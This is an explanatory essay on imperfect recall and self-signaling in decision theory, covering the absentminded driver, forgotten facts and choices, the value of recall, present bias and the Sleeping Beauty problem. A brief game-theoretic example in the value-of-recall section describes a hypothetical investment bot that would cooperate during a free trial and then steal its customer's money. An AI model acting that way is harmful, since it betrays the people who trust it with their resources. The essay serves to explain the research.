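# Imperfect recall and self-signaling: how an agent's time-slices fail to monitor one another

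## An agent as a sequence of time-slices linked by memory

Decision theorists often split an agent who acts over time into a sequence of time-slices. A time-slice is the agent at one occasion of choice, treated as a separate decision maker. For example, the person who sets an alarm at eleven at night is one slice, and the person who hears it at six is another. Because the two never coexist, the later slice knows about the earlier one only through memory and sometimes a trace such as a note on the fridge. Economists say that one decision maker monitors another to the extent that it can observe the other's actions, as when an employer checks on an employee. A later slice monitors an earlier one in the same sense.

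Two literatures study how this monitoring fails. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes an absentminded driver who comes to a highway exit and cannot tell whether it is the first or the second. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes people who remember their past actions but not the motives and feelings behind them, and so draw conclusions about themselves from what they did. Both papers build on game theory, which represents a decision problem as a tree.

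### Trees, information sets and recall

A decision tree starts from a single point, the root, and branches at every move. At some points the agent chooses an action, and at others chance determines the branch, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in an outcome with a payoff, a number for how much the agent values that outcome. For example, if someone either takes an umbrella or leaves it at home, and it then either rains or stays dry, the tree has four ends.

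The agent does not always know where it is in the tree. An information set is a set of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when it acts. For example, a traveler who packs without having seen the forecast is at one of two points, rain ahead or sun ahead, and both are in the same information set. Every point in the set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the agent could tell the points apart by its options. In Piccione and Rubinstein's model, the agent knows which information set it has reached and may form beliefs about which point it is at, but it cannot plan different actions for different points in the set.

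The traveler has forgotten nothing, because she never knew the forecast. The mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced perfect recall in 1953 to separate ignorance from forgetting. An agent has perfect recall if at every decision point it can reconstruct everything it knew and did earlier. A card player who remembers every card she has seen and every bid she has made has perfect recall, even though the other hands are hidden from her. Formally, each decision point has an ordered list of the information sets the agent passed through on the path from the root and the action it took at each. Piccione and Rubinstein call this list the agent's experience. Recall is perfect if any two points in the same information set have the same experience.

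Any failure of that test is imperfect recall. An ordinary example is a shopper who read the list at home and has forgotten it by the time he reaches the shop. A stranger case is absentmindedness, in which a single course of events passes through the same information set more than once. A patient standing at the medicine cabinet who cannot tell whether he has already stood there today is absentminded in this sense. Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, note that an absentminded player may forget whether he acted at all, which goes further than forgetting what he chose. Kuhn's definitions ruled out absentmindedness because, as Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) point out in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, he allowed no two moves of the same play to share an information set. For decades afterwards, game theorists did little work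 on imperfect recall of any kind, and Piccione and Rubinstein wrote their paper to reopen the subject.

A plan is a behavioral strategy, which assigns a probability to each action at each information set. The agent draws afresh at every visit. Suppose the patient will stand at the cabinet twice and wants to take exactly one pill. If he follows a fixed rule, he takes two pills or none. If he tosses a coin each time to decide, he takes exactly one pill half the time, which is the best he can do.

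Game theorists also use mixed strategies, in which the agent randomly picks one complete plan at the outset. According to Kuhn's theorem, as Foo and Schipper (2025) state it, an agent has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behavioral strategy that reaches each point of the tree with the same probability. This equivalence fails for the forgetful penalty taker whom Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use as their running example in *Imperfect-Recall Games*. She picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before the kick. She can score only if the two picks match. If one coin toss decided both picks, they would always match, but with a separate toss for each, they match only half the time. Because she would have to remember a single toss to use it twice, Tewolde and colleagues allow only behavioral strategies.

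Imperfect recall in the model covers more than forgetting. Piccione and Rubinstein note that a driver at the 17th exit may have forgotten the 16th, or may picture every intersection perfectly and still be unable to work out which one this is. Battigalli and Generoso go further and object that an information set does not separate what the rules of the game reveal to a player from what the player retains. In their chess example, two amateurs who write nothing down have to remember the earlier moves, whereas on an online platform they can see the full log. Their information sets would differ between the two settings even though their memories were the same. How well one slice can monitor another therefore depends on records as well as memory. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude records by assuming that their agent may not use any external device to keep track of what it would otherwise forget.

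The forgetful agent can also be an organization, a reading that Piccione and Rubinstein credit to John Isbell, writing in 1957. The organization's members have the same interests, act on different occasions, and each carry instructions. The organization has imperfect recall because its members cannot talk to one another or because it has to keep the instructions simple. For example, a night nurse may not know what the day nurse gave the patient, even though neither nurse has a bad memory.

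### One player for each information set

The multiself reading treats one decision maker as many agents, the reverse of Isbell's approach, which treated many agents as one forgetful decision maker. It gives every information set its own player, and all these players receive the original agent's payoffs. The theorist then looks for an equilibrium among them, a strategy from which no player gains by changing its own action alone. Kuhn had already mentioned such agents to "personalize the interpretation", though Heymann and colleagues add that his theory did not need them.

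Splitting an agent into time-slices is harmless if the agent has perfect recall and constant preferences. A strategy is then optimal if no single slice can improve on it, a result that Piccione and Rubinstein call the "no single improvement" property. Each slice must evaluate what it would gain if its information set were reached, even if the strategy never reaches that set.

A small game from Tewolde and colleagues, put here in an everyday setting, shows why. In the morning an agent books a table at one of two restaurants, one good and one mediocre, and in the evening it drives to one of them. Its payoff is 2 if it books the good restaurant and drives there, 1 if it does the same with the mediocre one, and 0 if it drives to the one it didn't book.

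An agent who remembers the booking can get from a bad plan to the best one by making one change at a time. Suppose the plan is to book the mediocre restaurant and drive there in the evening whatever the booking was. The morning slice cannot improve on this alone, because if it booked the good restaurant, the evening slice would still drive to the mediocre one. But the plan also covers an evening slice that it never reaches, which remembers booking the good restaurant. That slice would get 2 instead of 0 by driving there, so the plan fails the test. Once the plan is corrected at that point, the morning slice gains by booking the good restaurant, and this second change produces the best plan.

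Without memory, the evening slice no longer knows which table it has, so it has one information set instead of two. If the plan is to book the mediocre restaurant in the morning and drive there in the evening, the evening slice assumes that the morning slice followed the plan, and drives there. The morning slice expects this and books the mediocre restaurant. Neither can do better by switching alone, though both would be better off if they switched together. The loss has no upper limit, since raising the payoff of 2 to any larger number leaves the bad plan just as stable. Piccione and Rubinstein found the same thing in their own example.

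The difficulty does not arise at the planning stage, the moment before the first action, because the agent can then choose one strategy for all its slices. It picks the good restaurant for both. Imperfect recall removes the guarantee that slices checking their own actions one by one will end up with the plan the agent would have chosen at the start.

Absentmindedness makes the multiself reading ambiguous. The patient at the cabinet has one information set, and so counts as one player, but two of his time-slices reach that information set. The definition leaves open whether, when he considers taking a pill now, he is also deciding what he does on the other visit. Tewolde and colleagues describe this question as controversial.

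### What a later slice may fail to observe

First, a slice may not know its place in the sequence. The driver and the patient both know their situation and their plan but not how many times they have been in that situation before.

A slice may also know its position but not remember what earlier slices knew or did. The shopper has forgotten a fact that an earlier slice read, and the evening diner has forgotten what an earlier slice chose. These failures match the parts into which *Recall in extensive form games* (1999) divides perfect recall: an ordering of the information sets, and the requirement that players forget neither what they knew nor what they did. The literature that grew out of the driver puzzle deals with such failures.

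Finally, a slice may remember an action but not the reason for it. A man may recall that he drank nothing at last month's party, but not whether he wanted a drink and held back or had a headache and felt no temptation. A tree can represent this with a chance move that sets the strength of the craving, which the earlier slice feels and the later slice forgets. Formally, a forgotten motive is one more forgotten fact, but it deserves separate treatment because it concerns the agent's own character and the remembered action is evidence about it. The man's abstaining shows that he has some willpower if he resisted a craving, but shows nothing about him if he had a headache. An agent who foresees that later slices will reason this way has a new motive for abstaining now. Choosing an action partly for what later slices will infer from it about the agent's type is called self-signaling, and Bénabou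 and Tirole build their account of willpower on it.

### Slices that coordinate and slices that disagree

The driver's slices all receive the same payoff, as do the two slices in the restaurant game, so their only problem is coordination. If the morning slice could leave a note about the booking, it would write the truth, and the evening slice would have no reason to doubt it.

Slices can want different things even when no memory fails. The economist Robert Strotz analyzed this case in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which gave economics its picture of a person as a succession of selves. His consumer has a fixed stock to spread over time. The slice that chooses at time τ gives satisfaction at a later date t the weight λ(t − τ), which depends only on how far away the date is. Strotz asks whether later slices will keep to the plan that the first slice thought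 best.

The slice at τ weights a future date t relative to another future date s by the ratio λ(t − τ)/λ(s − τ). If the consumer discounts at a constant rate, so that λ(d) = k^d for some constant k, this ratio equals k^(t − s). Because the ratio no longer depends on τ, every slice weighs the two dates the same way, and later slices keep to the original plan. Strotz calls this the harmony case and shows that no other form of λ guarantees it.

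He doubted that it comes naturally to people. He guessed that most of us are born giving extra weight to what is close at hand, and that upbringing teaches us to plan as though we did not. This tendency is now called present bias. Each time-slice gives extra weight to its own immediate costs and pleasures, so the slices disagree about what to do. Suppose a chore will cost 3 units of effort tomorrow and bring a benefit of 4 the day after, and each slice counts everything later than its own day at half its value. Today's slice values the chore at 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and wants it done. Tomorrow's slice counts the effort at full weight, values the chore at 2 − 3 = −1, and puts it off, even if it remembers yesterday's resolution perfectly.

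Strotz saw two sensible responses for someone who knows this about himself. One is precommitment, which removes the later slice's options or attaches a penalty to them. Strotz had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. The other is consistent planning, choosing the best plan among those that later slices will actually carry out. He did not think there was any neutral standpoint for deciding which slice is right. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals," he wrote, and weighing one against another raises the same problems as weighing the interests of different people.

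Strotz's consumer can influence later slices through the options and resources he leaves them. If his memory is also imperfect, he can influence what they believe. A smoker who has just given in may want tomorrow's slice to keep trying to quit, and that slice is more likely to try if it blames the lapse on a terrible day at work and not on a weak will, so the smoker has a reason to remember the day as worse than it was. Bénabou and Tirole treat such distortions as a limit on how far people can regulate themselves, and the abstract of *Willpower and Personal Rules* calls them "opportunistic distortions of memory or attribution". The absentminded driver has no comparable reason to deceive himself at the next exit, because he will want the same thing there as he wants now.

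## Forgetting a fact, a choice or one's place in the sequence

Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate imperfect recall with three small decision problems. The agent forgets a fact in one, a choice in another and its place in the sequence in the third. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, note that the corresponding parts of perfect recall are independent, so an agent can have two of them without the third.

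The agent's preferences stay the same throughout each problem, but the three kinds of forgetting do different amounts of harm. Forgetting a choice does no harm if the agent plans ahead, whereas forgetting a fact can do harm even then. If the agent forgets its place in the sequence, the best plan can involve choosing at random, and on one natural way of reasoning the agent will not want to stick to that plan.

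### A forgotten fact

A woman has one of two illnesses, each with probability 1/2. In the morning she learns from a test which one she has. She can take a mild remedy at once or wait until the evening and take one of two stronger drugs, L or R. By evening she will have forgotten the result. The mild remedy is worth 2 against either illness. L is worth 3 against illness 1 and −2 against illness 2, while R is worth −6 against illness 1 and 4 against illness 2. The structure is Piccione and Rubinstein's, but the payoffs here and in the next example are illustrative.

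A plan says what to do in the morning for each illness and which drug to take in the evening. These are the plans worth comparing:

| Plan | Illness 1 | Illness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild remedy in both cases | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mild remedy for illness 1, wait with illness 2, then R | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Wait with illness 1, mild remedy for illness 2, then L | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Wait in both cases, then L | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
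| Wait in both cases, then R | −6 | 4 | −1 |

The best plan averages 3. She can follow it despite forgetting the result, because the evening slice can work the result out. Under the plan she waits only if she has illness 2, so if she is still waiting for a drug in the evening, she must have illness 2. If she remembered the result, she would take the right drug in both cases and average 3.5, so forgetting lowers her average by half a point.

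Suppose the test shows illness 1. The plan gives her 2, but she would rather wait and take L, which is worth 3. Piccione and Rubinstein call a plan time consistent if, at every information set it reaches, no other plan for the remainder would give a higher expected payoff. The best plan is not time consistent, and neither is any other plan in this example. A time-consistent plan would have to end in L for illness 1 and in R for illness 2, but the evening slice cannot tell the two illnesses apart.

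Whether she can act on her new preference depends on what she will still remember in the evening. If she simply waits, the evening slice, assuming she followed the original plan, takes R, and she gets −6 instead of 2. To gain, she must also change the evening choice. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) suggest how that could happen in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to critics. An officer watching the enemy may be unable to describe its position to the artillery but can still send word whether to fire. Similarly, a person may forget a long report but remember what she concluded from it.

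But if the woman can carry the words "take L" into the evening, they are as useful to her as the test result. Had she known when planning that she could do this, she would have planned to take the right drug in both cases. Her plan and her later preference therefore conflict only if she gains this ability after planning. The decision tree doesn't show whether she has it. Piccione and Rubinstein say that a complete model should specify whether the agent can choose when to decide, and how far it can use what it knows early on to influence what it does later.

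### A forgotten choice

The next problem has the same structure as the restaurant game. An earlier slice picks L or R, and a later slice that has forgotten the pick chooses l or r. The payoff is 2 for R followed by r, 1 for L followed by l, and 0 for a mismatch. As with the mediocre restaurant, the plan (L, l) is stable, because a slice that switches alone gets 0 instead of 1. A slice that switches with probability q gets 1 − q on average, which is also less than 1.

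The two slices can't reach the better match through small joint changes either. Suppose each moves to its right-hand option with probability ε. Both move with probability ε² and both stay put with probability (1 − ε)², so the expected payoff is 2ε² + (1 − ε)² = 1 − 2ε + 3ε². This is below 1 for any ε between 0 and 2/3. An agent that tested only small changes to its plan, even to both slices at once, would conclude that it couldn't improve on (L, l).

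An agent that chooses (R, r) at the planning stage gets 2, as much as it would get with a perfect memory, and has no reason to change its mind later. The earlier slice acts at the start, so the plans it compares for the remainder are complete plans. (L, l) therefore fails the time-consistency test, while (R, r) passes.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, for a whole class of problems without absentmindedness, a plan is optimal if and only if it is time consistent. The class has one further condition: if the agent cannot tell apart points on different branches of a chance move, she must have passed through the same information sets on the way to each. The example of the woman with the test result violates this condition because she was in a different information set for each illness.

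Forgotten choices are also easier to handle computationally. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) discuss games with "A-loss recall", in which every loss of information traces back to a player forgetting its own action. If such a game has one player, known algorithms find the best plan in polynomial time. If the player can also forget what chance revealed, the problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Gimbert and colleagues show how to convert any game without absentmindedness into an equivalent game with A-loss recall, but the new game may be exponentially larger, so the conversion does not remove the difficulty.

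### A forgotten place

The absentminded driver plans his trip home before he leaves the bar. To get home, he has to take the second exit off the highway, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area and has a payoff of 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, for a payoff of 1. He knows that when he reaches an exit, he will not be able to tell whether it is the first or the second.

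Suppose first that he cannot randomize. He then has only two plans. If he exits whenever he sees an intersection, he leaves at the first one and gets 0. If he always continues, he reaches the motel and gets 1. So at the bar he decides to continue.

Then he reaches an intersection. Since his plan takes him through both, he assigns probability 1/2 to each. Exiting now is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and continuing to the motel is worth only 1, so he wants to exit. But if he always exits at intersections, he could never have reached the second one. This must be the first, so he should continue. If he always continues, however, the two intersections are again equally likely, and he should exit. Assuming that he always makes the same choice therefore gives him a reason to make the other one.

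He can avoid this circle by randomizing. Let p be the probability that he continues at each intersection. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². The slope is 4 − 6p, so the best value is p = 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Even flipping a fair coin would give him 1.25, more than he gets from always continuing.

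To see what he should believe when he reaches an intersection, suppose he follows this plan on nine trips. He exits at the first intersection on three trips and reaches the second on the other six. At the second, he exits on two trips and goes on to the motel on four. He therefore faces the first intersection nine times and the second six times. If he counts all fifteen occasions equally, he believes he is at the first intersection with probability 9/15 = 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein use this belief in their main analysis, though they also describe a rival way of counting and do not claim to know which is right.

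Suppose he now reconsiders his whole strategy and chooses a new p for this intersection and any later one. If he is at the first, he can expect 4p − 3p², as he could at the bar. If he is at the second, he can expect 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Weighted by his belief, this comes to

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

The maximum value is 1.8, at p = 1/3, compared with 1.6 at the original p = 2/3. He therefore wants to exit with probability 2/3, twice as often as he planned.

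Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, repeat the calculation and conclude that the driver would be tempted to exit for certain. That overstates the temptation. Exiting for certain (p = 0) is worth 1.6, the same as keeping to the plan. It beats continuing for certain, which is worth 1, but the driver has better options than either.

A driver who adopts the new value, 1/3, reaches the second intersection less often, so he should now assign probability 3/4 to being at the first. With that belief the best value of p is 1/2, which changes the belief again. In general, a driver who continues with probability p is at the first intersection with probability 1/(1 + p), and reconsidering leads him from p to 2/3 − p/2. Starting from 2/3, he moves to 1/3, then 1/2, 5/12 and 11/24, converging to 4/9. Reconsidering leaves p unchanged only when p = 4/9.

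Evaluated from the bar, that strategy is worth 4 × 4/9 − 3 × 16/81 = 32/27, or about 1.19. This is less than the 4/3 he would get by sticking to his plan, and less than the 1.25 he would get by tossing a fair coin at each intersection.

The original paper describes this strategy as exiting with probability 5/9, which is the same as continuing with probability 4/9. In their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein first give the exit probability correctly as 5/9 but later describe the same strategy as continuing with probability 5/9. The later description is a slip, because a driver who continued with probability 5/9 and then reconsidered would switch to continuing with probability 7/18.

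The driver's change of mind does not depend on having a random plan. Piccione and Rubinstein give another example in which the agent may randomize but does best not to. The agent chooses left or right at two points it cannot tell apart, then again at a third point it can recognize. Going left three times yields 1, going left, right and right yields 3, and every other route yields 0. If a is the probability of going left at each of the two confusable points and b the probability of going left at the end, the expected payoff is a²b + 3a(1 − a)(1 − b). To get 3, the agent has to act differently at two points it cannot tell apart, so no plan can guarantee that payoff. The highest expected payoff is 1, which the agent gets only by always going left. But an agent following this plan will think, at either of the confusable points, that it may well be at the second. If it gives the two points equal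 probability, going right at the current point and again at the end has an expected payoff of 1.5, compared with 1 for keeping to the plan.

An agent can also lose its place without being absentminded. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, chance determines the order in which the agent reaches two information sets. A hiker on a loop trail, for instance, does not know which way round she is walking. She passes a red hut and a blue hut and can tell them apart, but at either hut she cannot remember whether she has already passed the other. The payoffs, again illustrative, are 3 for spending the night at the first hut she reaches, 0 for the second, and 2 for walking past both. Her best plan is to stop at whichever hut she sees, which gives her 3. But if she plans to walk past both, then at each hut she thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so she expects 1.5 from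 stopping and 2 from walking on. She expects only 1 if she walks past this hut but resolves to stop at the other. The plan to walk past both is therefore time consistent, even though it gives her a third less than the best plan.

### How the driver differs from someone who changes their mind

Piccione and Rubinstein stress that the driver's case is "not a standard example of time inconsistency". In standard examples, something changes between the plan and the action. It may be the agent's tastes, as when someone keeps putting off a chore, or the agent's information about chance, as when a card player sees a new card and drops her earlier plan.

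The driver values home, the motel and the disastrous area exactly as he did at the bar. He has learned nothing about chance, because his problem has no chance moves. He has only reached an intersection, as he knew for certain he would.

Two principles that usually agree now conflict. The first is that someone who has chosen the best plan needn't reconsider it unless their tastes or information change. The second is that one should always choose what maximizes expected payoff given one's present beliefs. With perfect recall, an optimal plan remains optimal while the agent carries it out, so the agent can follow both.

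Piccione and Rubinstein think the driver should obviously commit to the plan made at the bar, but they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. Some later writers deny that there is a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, grant that the considerations at the bar and at the intersection differ but deny that they are inconsistent. Milano and Perea argue that the first principle, which they discuss as "no news, no change", does not apply because seeing an exit is news.

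The trouble arises partly because the driver's belief is about something his own actions affect. In ordinary decision theory, as Leonard Savage set it out, an agent is uncertain about facts that its action does not affect, such as the weather when it decides whether to carry an umbrella. But whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on what he did at the first. He has only one rule for both, so changing it may also change the belief that led him to change it. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore raise the possibility that an agent in such problems should not use these beliefs to maximize expected payoff at all.

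### Why only absentmindedness rewards randomizing

The driver gets 4/3 by randomizing and at most 1 without it. The woman with the test result and the agent who forgets its choice gain nothing from randomizing. John Isbell showed in 1957 that the same is true in every decision problem without absentmindedness. For each behavioral strategy in such a problem, there is a strategy without randomizing that does at least as well.

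The proof starts by fixing the agent's behavior everywhere except at one information set. Without absentmindedness, each path through the tree visits this set at most once, so the path's probability includes at most one factor that the agent chooses there. The expected payoff is therefore a weighted average of what the available actions would yield, plus a constant for the paths that miss the set. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so the agent loses nothing by choosing the best action for certain. Repeating this at each information set in turn removes all randomizing without lowering the payoff.

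The forgotten choice illustrates the argument. If the earlier slice chooses R with probability p and the later slice chooses r with probability q, the expected payoff is 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For any fixed q, this is a straight line in p, so it peaks at p = 0 or p = 1. The driver's payoff, 4p − 3p², contains a squared term because he uses the same p twice on one trip, so it can peak at a value of p between 0 and 1.

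Isbell also showed that in any tree with absentmindedness, some payoffs make randomizing strictly better. Such a tree has a path that passes through the same information set twice and takes a different action each time. If the outcome at the end of that path has a payoff of 1 and every other outcome has a payoff of 0, an agent that does not randomize always gets 0, because it repeats its action and never reaches that outcome. An agent that gives every action some probability reaches it at least sometimes.

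Randomizing once, at the start, does not help the driver. If he tosses a coin at the bar to decide between always exiting and always continuing, his expected payoff is an average of 0 and 1. Like the patient at the medicine cabinet, he needs a fresh toss each time he has to choose. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that a single agent with perfect recall never has a strict reason to randomize, but one with imperfect recall may. Isbell showed more specifically that forgetting facts or choices never gives a lone agent a reason to randomize unless it is also absentminded.

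### How much recall is worth

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure how much an agent would gain from perfect recall. Their value of recall is the best expected payoff with perfect recall divided by the best expected payoff without it, assuming no payoff is negative. A value of 1 means that perfect recall would not raise the best expected payoff.

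When they restore the agent's memory, it regains only what it once knew or did. In one of their games, the best expected payoff is 2/3 without recall, 3/2 with recall, and 2 if the agent can also see a chance move that was always hidden from it. The value of recall is 3/2 divided by 2/3, or 9/4. The increase from 3/2 to 2 comes from new information.

The value of recall is 3 for the driver, because with a working memory he is certain to get home and receives 4 instead of 4/3. It is 1 for the agent that forgets its choice. Some of the woman's payoffs are negative, so they need adjusting first. Adding 6 to each makes her best average 9 without memory and 9.5 with it, so her value of recall is about 1.06.

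Berker and colleagues prove that the value of recall is always 1 for a single agent if there is neither absentmindedness nor chance. The path to the best outcome then visits each information set at most once, so the agent can plan in advance which action to take at each one. With no chance events to divert it, the agent can follow that path without remembering anything. So if an agent plans optimally, any loss from forgetting must involve absentmindedness, chance or both.

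For absentmindedness, they limit the value of recall using the highest probability with which the agent can reach a given outcome. Suppose that to reach the outcome, the agent must pass through an information set n times and take a certain action on k of those visits. An agent aiming only for this outcome should take that action with probability k/n each time. Multiplying these probabilities along the path gives the outcome's absentmindedness coefficient. To get home, the driver must continue once and exit once, so he should do each with probability 1/2, and the coefficient is 1/4. If there are no chance moves, the value of recall is at most 1 divided by the coefficient of the best outcome. For the driver this limit is 4, but the actual value is 3 because he also gets some payoff if he misses his exit and ends up at the motel.

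Berker and colleagues describe a player, Lenny, who chooses left or right over an even number of rounds and has his memory wiped after each one. He wins 1 if he goes left in every round of the first half and right in every round of the second, and otherwise gets nothing. He could always win if he had his memory, but without it his best strategy is to toss a fair coin each round, which over ten rounds wins with probability 1/1,024.

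A different limit applies when there is no absentmindedness and only one chance move. The value of recall is then at most the number of results that move can have. For several chance moves, Berker and colleagues calculate the limit step by step from the end of the tree. Their example is Dory, who sees which of n equally likely results chance has produced and must copy it twice. She remembers it for the first copy but has forgotten it by the second, so she succeeds with probability 1/n. With memory she would always succeed. The woman's problem has two possible illnesses, so recall could at most double her payoff, as it would if the right drug were worth 1 and everything else 0. With the payoffs in the table, recall matters much less, because the mild remedy protects her from the worst mistakes.

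When a problem contains both absentmindedness and chance, the value of recall is at most the largest chance limit divided by the smallest absentmindedness coefficient.

The limits depend on the tree, and for chance they can be far from exact. For problems without absentmindedness, *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the most that recall could be worth in a given tree if one were free to choose the payoffs. The result depends on which pairs of outcomes conflict. Two outcomes conflict if reaching them requires different actions at the same information set, so that no forgetful plan can aim for both.

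For example, suppose chance picks one of five equally likely situations, and the agent wins 1 if it acts correctly. Arrange the five in a ring, and suppose a forgetful agent can't act correctly in both of two neighboring situations. An agent with memory can succeed in all five. A forgetful agent can succeed in at most two, since any three would include a pair of neighbors, so its best expected payoff is 2/5 and the value of recall is 5/2. In general, calculating the exact value of recall is harder than an NP-complete problem, under standard assumptions about complexity classes.

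The 2024 paper also considers an agent that can remember only some things, like a person with room for only a few notes. This agent can split its information sets only a limited number of times. Choosing the splits that help most is NP-hard, even for someone who can look up the best achievable payoff of any single-player problem.

A lone agent that plans optimally can never lose by gaining a memory, because it can ignore what it remembers. When there is a second player, gaining a memory can leave the agent worse off. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that offers a customer, Alice, a free trial before it handles her money. If the bot cooperates during the trial and afterwards, it gets 2 and Alice gets 1. If it cooperates during the trial but then runs off with the money, it gets 3 and she gets nothing. If it cheats during the trial, the game ends and it gets nothing.

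Suppose the bot cannot tell whether the trial is over, and cooperates with probability p each time. Its expected payoff is 2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p², which is highest at p = 1. The bot therefore always cooperates, and Alice can trust it. A bot with perfect recall would cooperate during the trial and steal afterwards. Alice would foresee this and walk away, leaving the bot with nothing and herself with only the small sum she started with.

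Schlegel and Sun look for situations in which a player would choose to forget for this kind of reason, such as the sale of information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but once he has seen it he no longer needs to pay, so the seller refuses to show it. If the buyer can commit to forgetting whatever he decides not to buy, the seller can safely let him look.

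## What to believe when one cannot tell which occasion it is

The driver wanted to change his plan because he thought he might already be at the second intersection. A self-locating belief is the probability an agent assigns to the present occasion being a particular one. Piccione and Rubinstein define two rules for forming such beliefs, and the driver's 3/5 came from one of them.

To compare the rules, suppose the driver tosses a fair coin at each intersection and makes four trips with typical results. On two trips he leaves at the first exit, on one he leaves at the second and gets home, and on one he reaches the motel. He therefore visits the first intersection four times and the second twice.

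The visit-frequency rule, which produced the 3/5, weights every visit equally, so the probability of being at the first intersection here is 4/6, or 2/3. In general, the probability of being at a decision point is the chance of reaching it divided by the sum of the chances of reaching each point in the information set. Here that is 1/(1 + 1/2). The sum can exceed 1 because one trip can reach both points.

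The other rule, Z-consistency, gives every trip the same weight and splits it equally among the trip's visits. The two trips that end at the first exit count fully towards the first intersection. The other two each count half towards the first intersection and half towards the second. The first intersection therefore gets 3/4 of the weight.

Without absentmindedness the rules always agree, since no trip then visits the same information set twice.

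### Sleeping Beauty

The rules also disagree when chance alone determines the number of visits. Piccione and Rubinstein gave a small example of this kind, and Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, turned the same structure into a puzzle that philosophers still debate. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. After heads, they wake her once, on Monday. After tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, and every awakening feels the same. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

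She could be in any of three situations: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. The visit-frequency rule gives each of them 1/3. Z-consistency gives 1/2 to Monday after heads and 1/4 to each of the others. Philosophers call those who answer 1/3 for heads thirders and those who answer 1/2 halfers. The names refer to the methods, which give other numbers in other problems. According to Ackermans's *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (2026), most published positions are thirder.

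Elga reaches 1/3 by first supposing that someone tells Beauty the coin landed tails. She then knows it is either Monday or Tuesday, and nothing in her experience favors either day, so she should consider them equally likely. "Tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" must therefore have been equally likely before she heard about the coin.

Suppose someone tells her instead that it is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday whatever happens, so they can wait until Monday night to toss the coin. Elga thinks that she should then give heads 1/2, as for any fair coin that is still to be tossed. Monday after heads is therefore as likely as Monday after tails. This makes all three situations equally likely, so heads has probability 1/3.

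David Lewis, replying to Elga in 2001, argued that Beauty should still give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes. She gives it 1/2 on Sunday, and only new, relevant evidence should change that. When she wakes, she learns only that she is awake, which she knew all along would happen.

Lewis has to reject Elga's claim about Monday. If Beauty gives 1/2 to Monday after heads and 1/4 to each situation after tails, learning that it is Monday rules out Tuesday after tails. Her credence in heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Many philosophers find this implausible. Double halfers answer 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday, so she can't update on the day in the usual way. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2007) defends a hybrid model of this kind and argues that it only appears to break the usual rule for updating.

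Elga agrees that Beauty learns nothing new about the world when she wakes, but he argues that her place in time is now relevant to how the coin landed. If it is Monday, heads has probability 1/2, and if it is Tuesday, heads is impossible, so the overall probability of heads must be below 1/2. This explains how a belief could change without new information about the world, but it won't persuade Lewis, who gives heads 2/3 on Monday. Since he thinks it is Monday with probability 3/4, his overall probability for heads is still 1/2.

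Elga's answer also conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. On Sunday Beauty is certain that on Monday she will assign heads a probability of 1/3, without having received new information or suffered any mental lapse. The principle implies that she should already assign heads 1/3 on Sunday. Elga concludes that the principle is false.

Ackermans tries to refute Lewis from Lewis's own premises by giving Beauty a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday mornings, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she cannot tell which day it is, but she has learned nothing about the coin, so her credence in heads is 1/2. Part of that 1/2 belongs to Tuesday after heads, when nobody will wake her. Once the researchers wake her, she can rule that situation out, and her credence in heads falls below 1/2. If she gave each of the four combinations of day and coin result 1/4 while dreaming,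 her credence in heads falls to 1/3.

A halfer could reply that a Beauty who doesn't dream is in a different position. Ackermans answers that the memory of a dream is no evidence about the coin, so it should make no difference. That is persuasive if what Beauty should believe depends only on her current evidence. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, denies that it does. Because Beauty is bound to lose information if the coin lands tails, Schwarz asks which way of updating would make her later beliefs as accurate as possible, judged from Sunday.

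The result depends on how one scores the two awakenings after tails. Ackermans explains that adding their scores leads to 1/3, while averaging them, which Schwarz prefers, leads to 1/2. This choice is much like the one between counting visits and counting trips. Ackermans also shows that averaging leads to 1/3 if Beauty updates in two steps, first when she dreams and then when she wakes.

The disagreement is partly about how time-slices relate to one another. In his blog post *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz argues that 1/2 is the most plausible answer if rationality requires a person's beliefs to fit together over time. He thinks the answer is 1/3 if there is no such requirement.

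### The forgetful passenger

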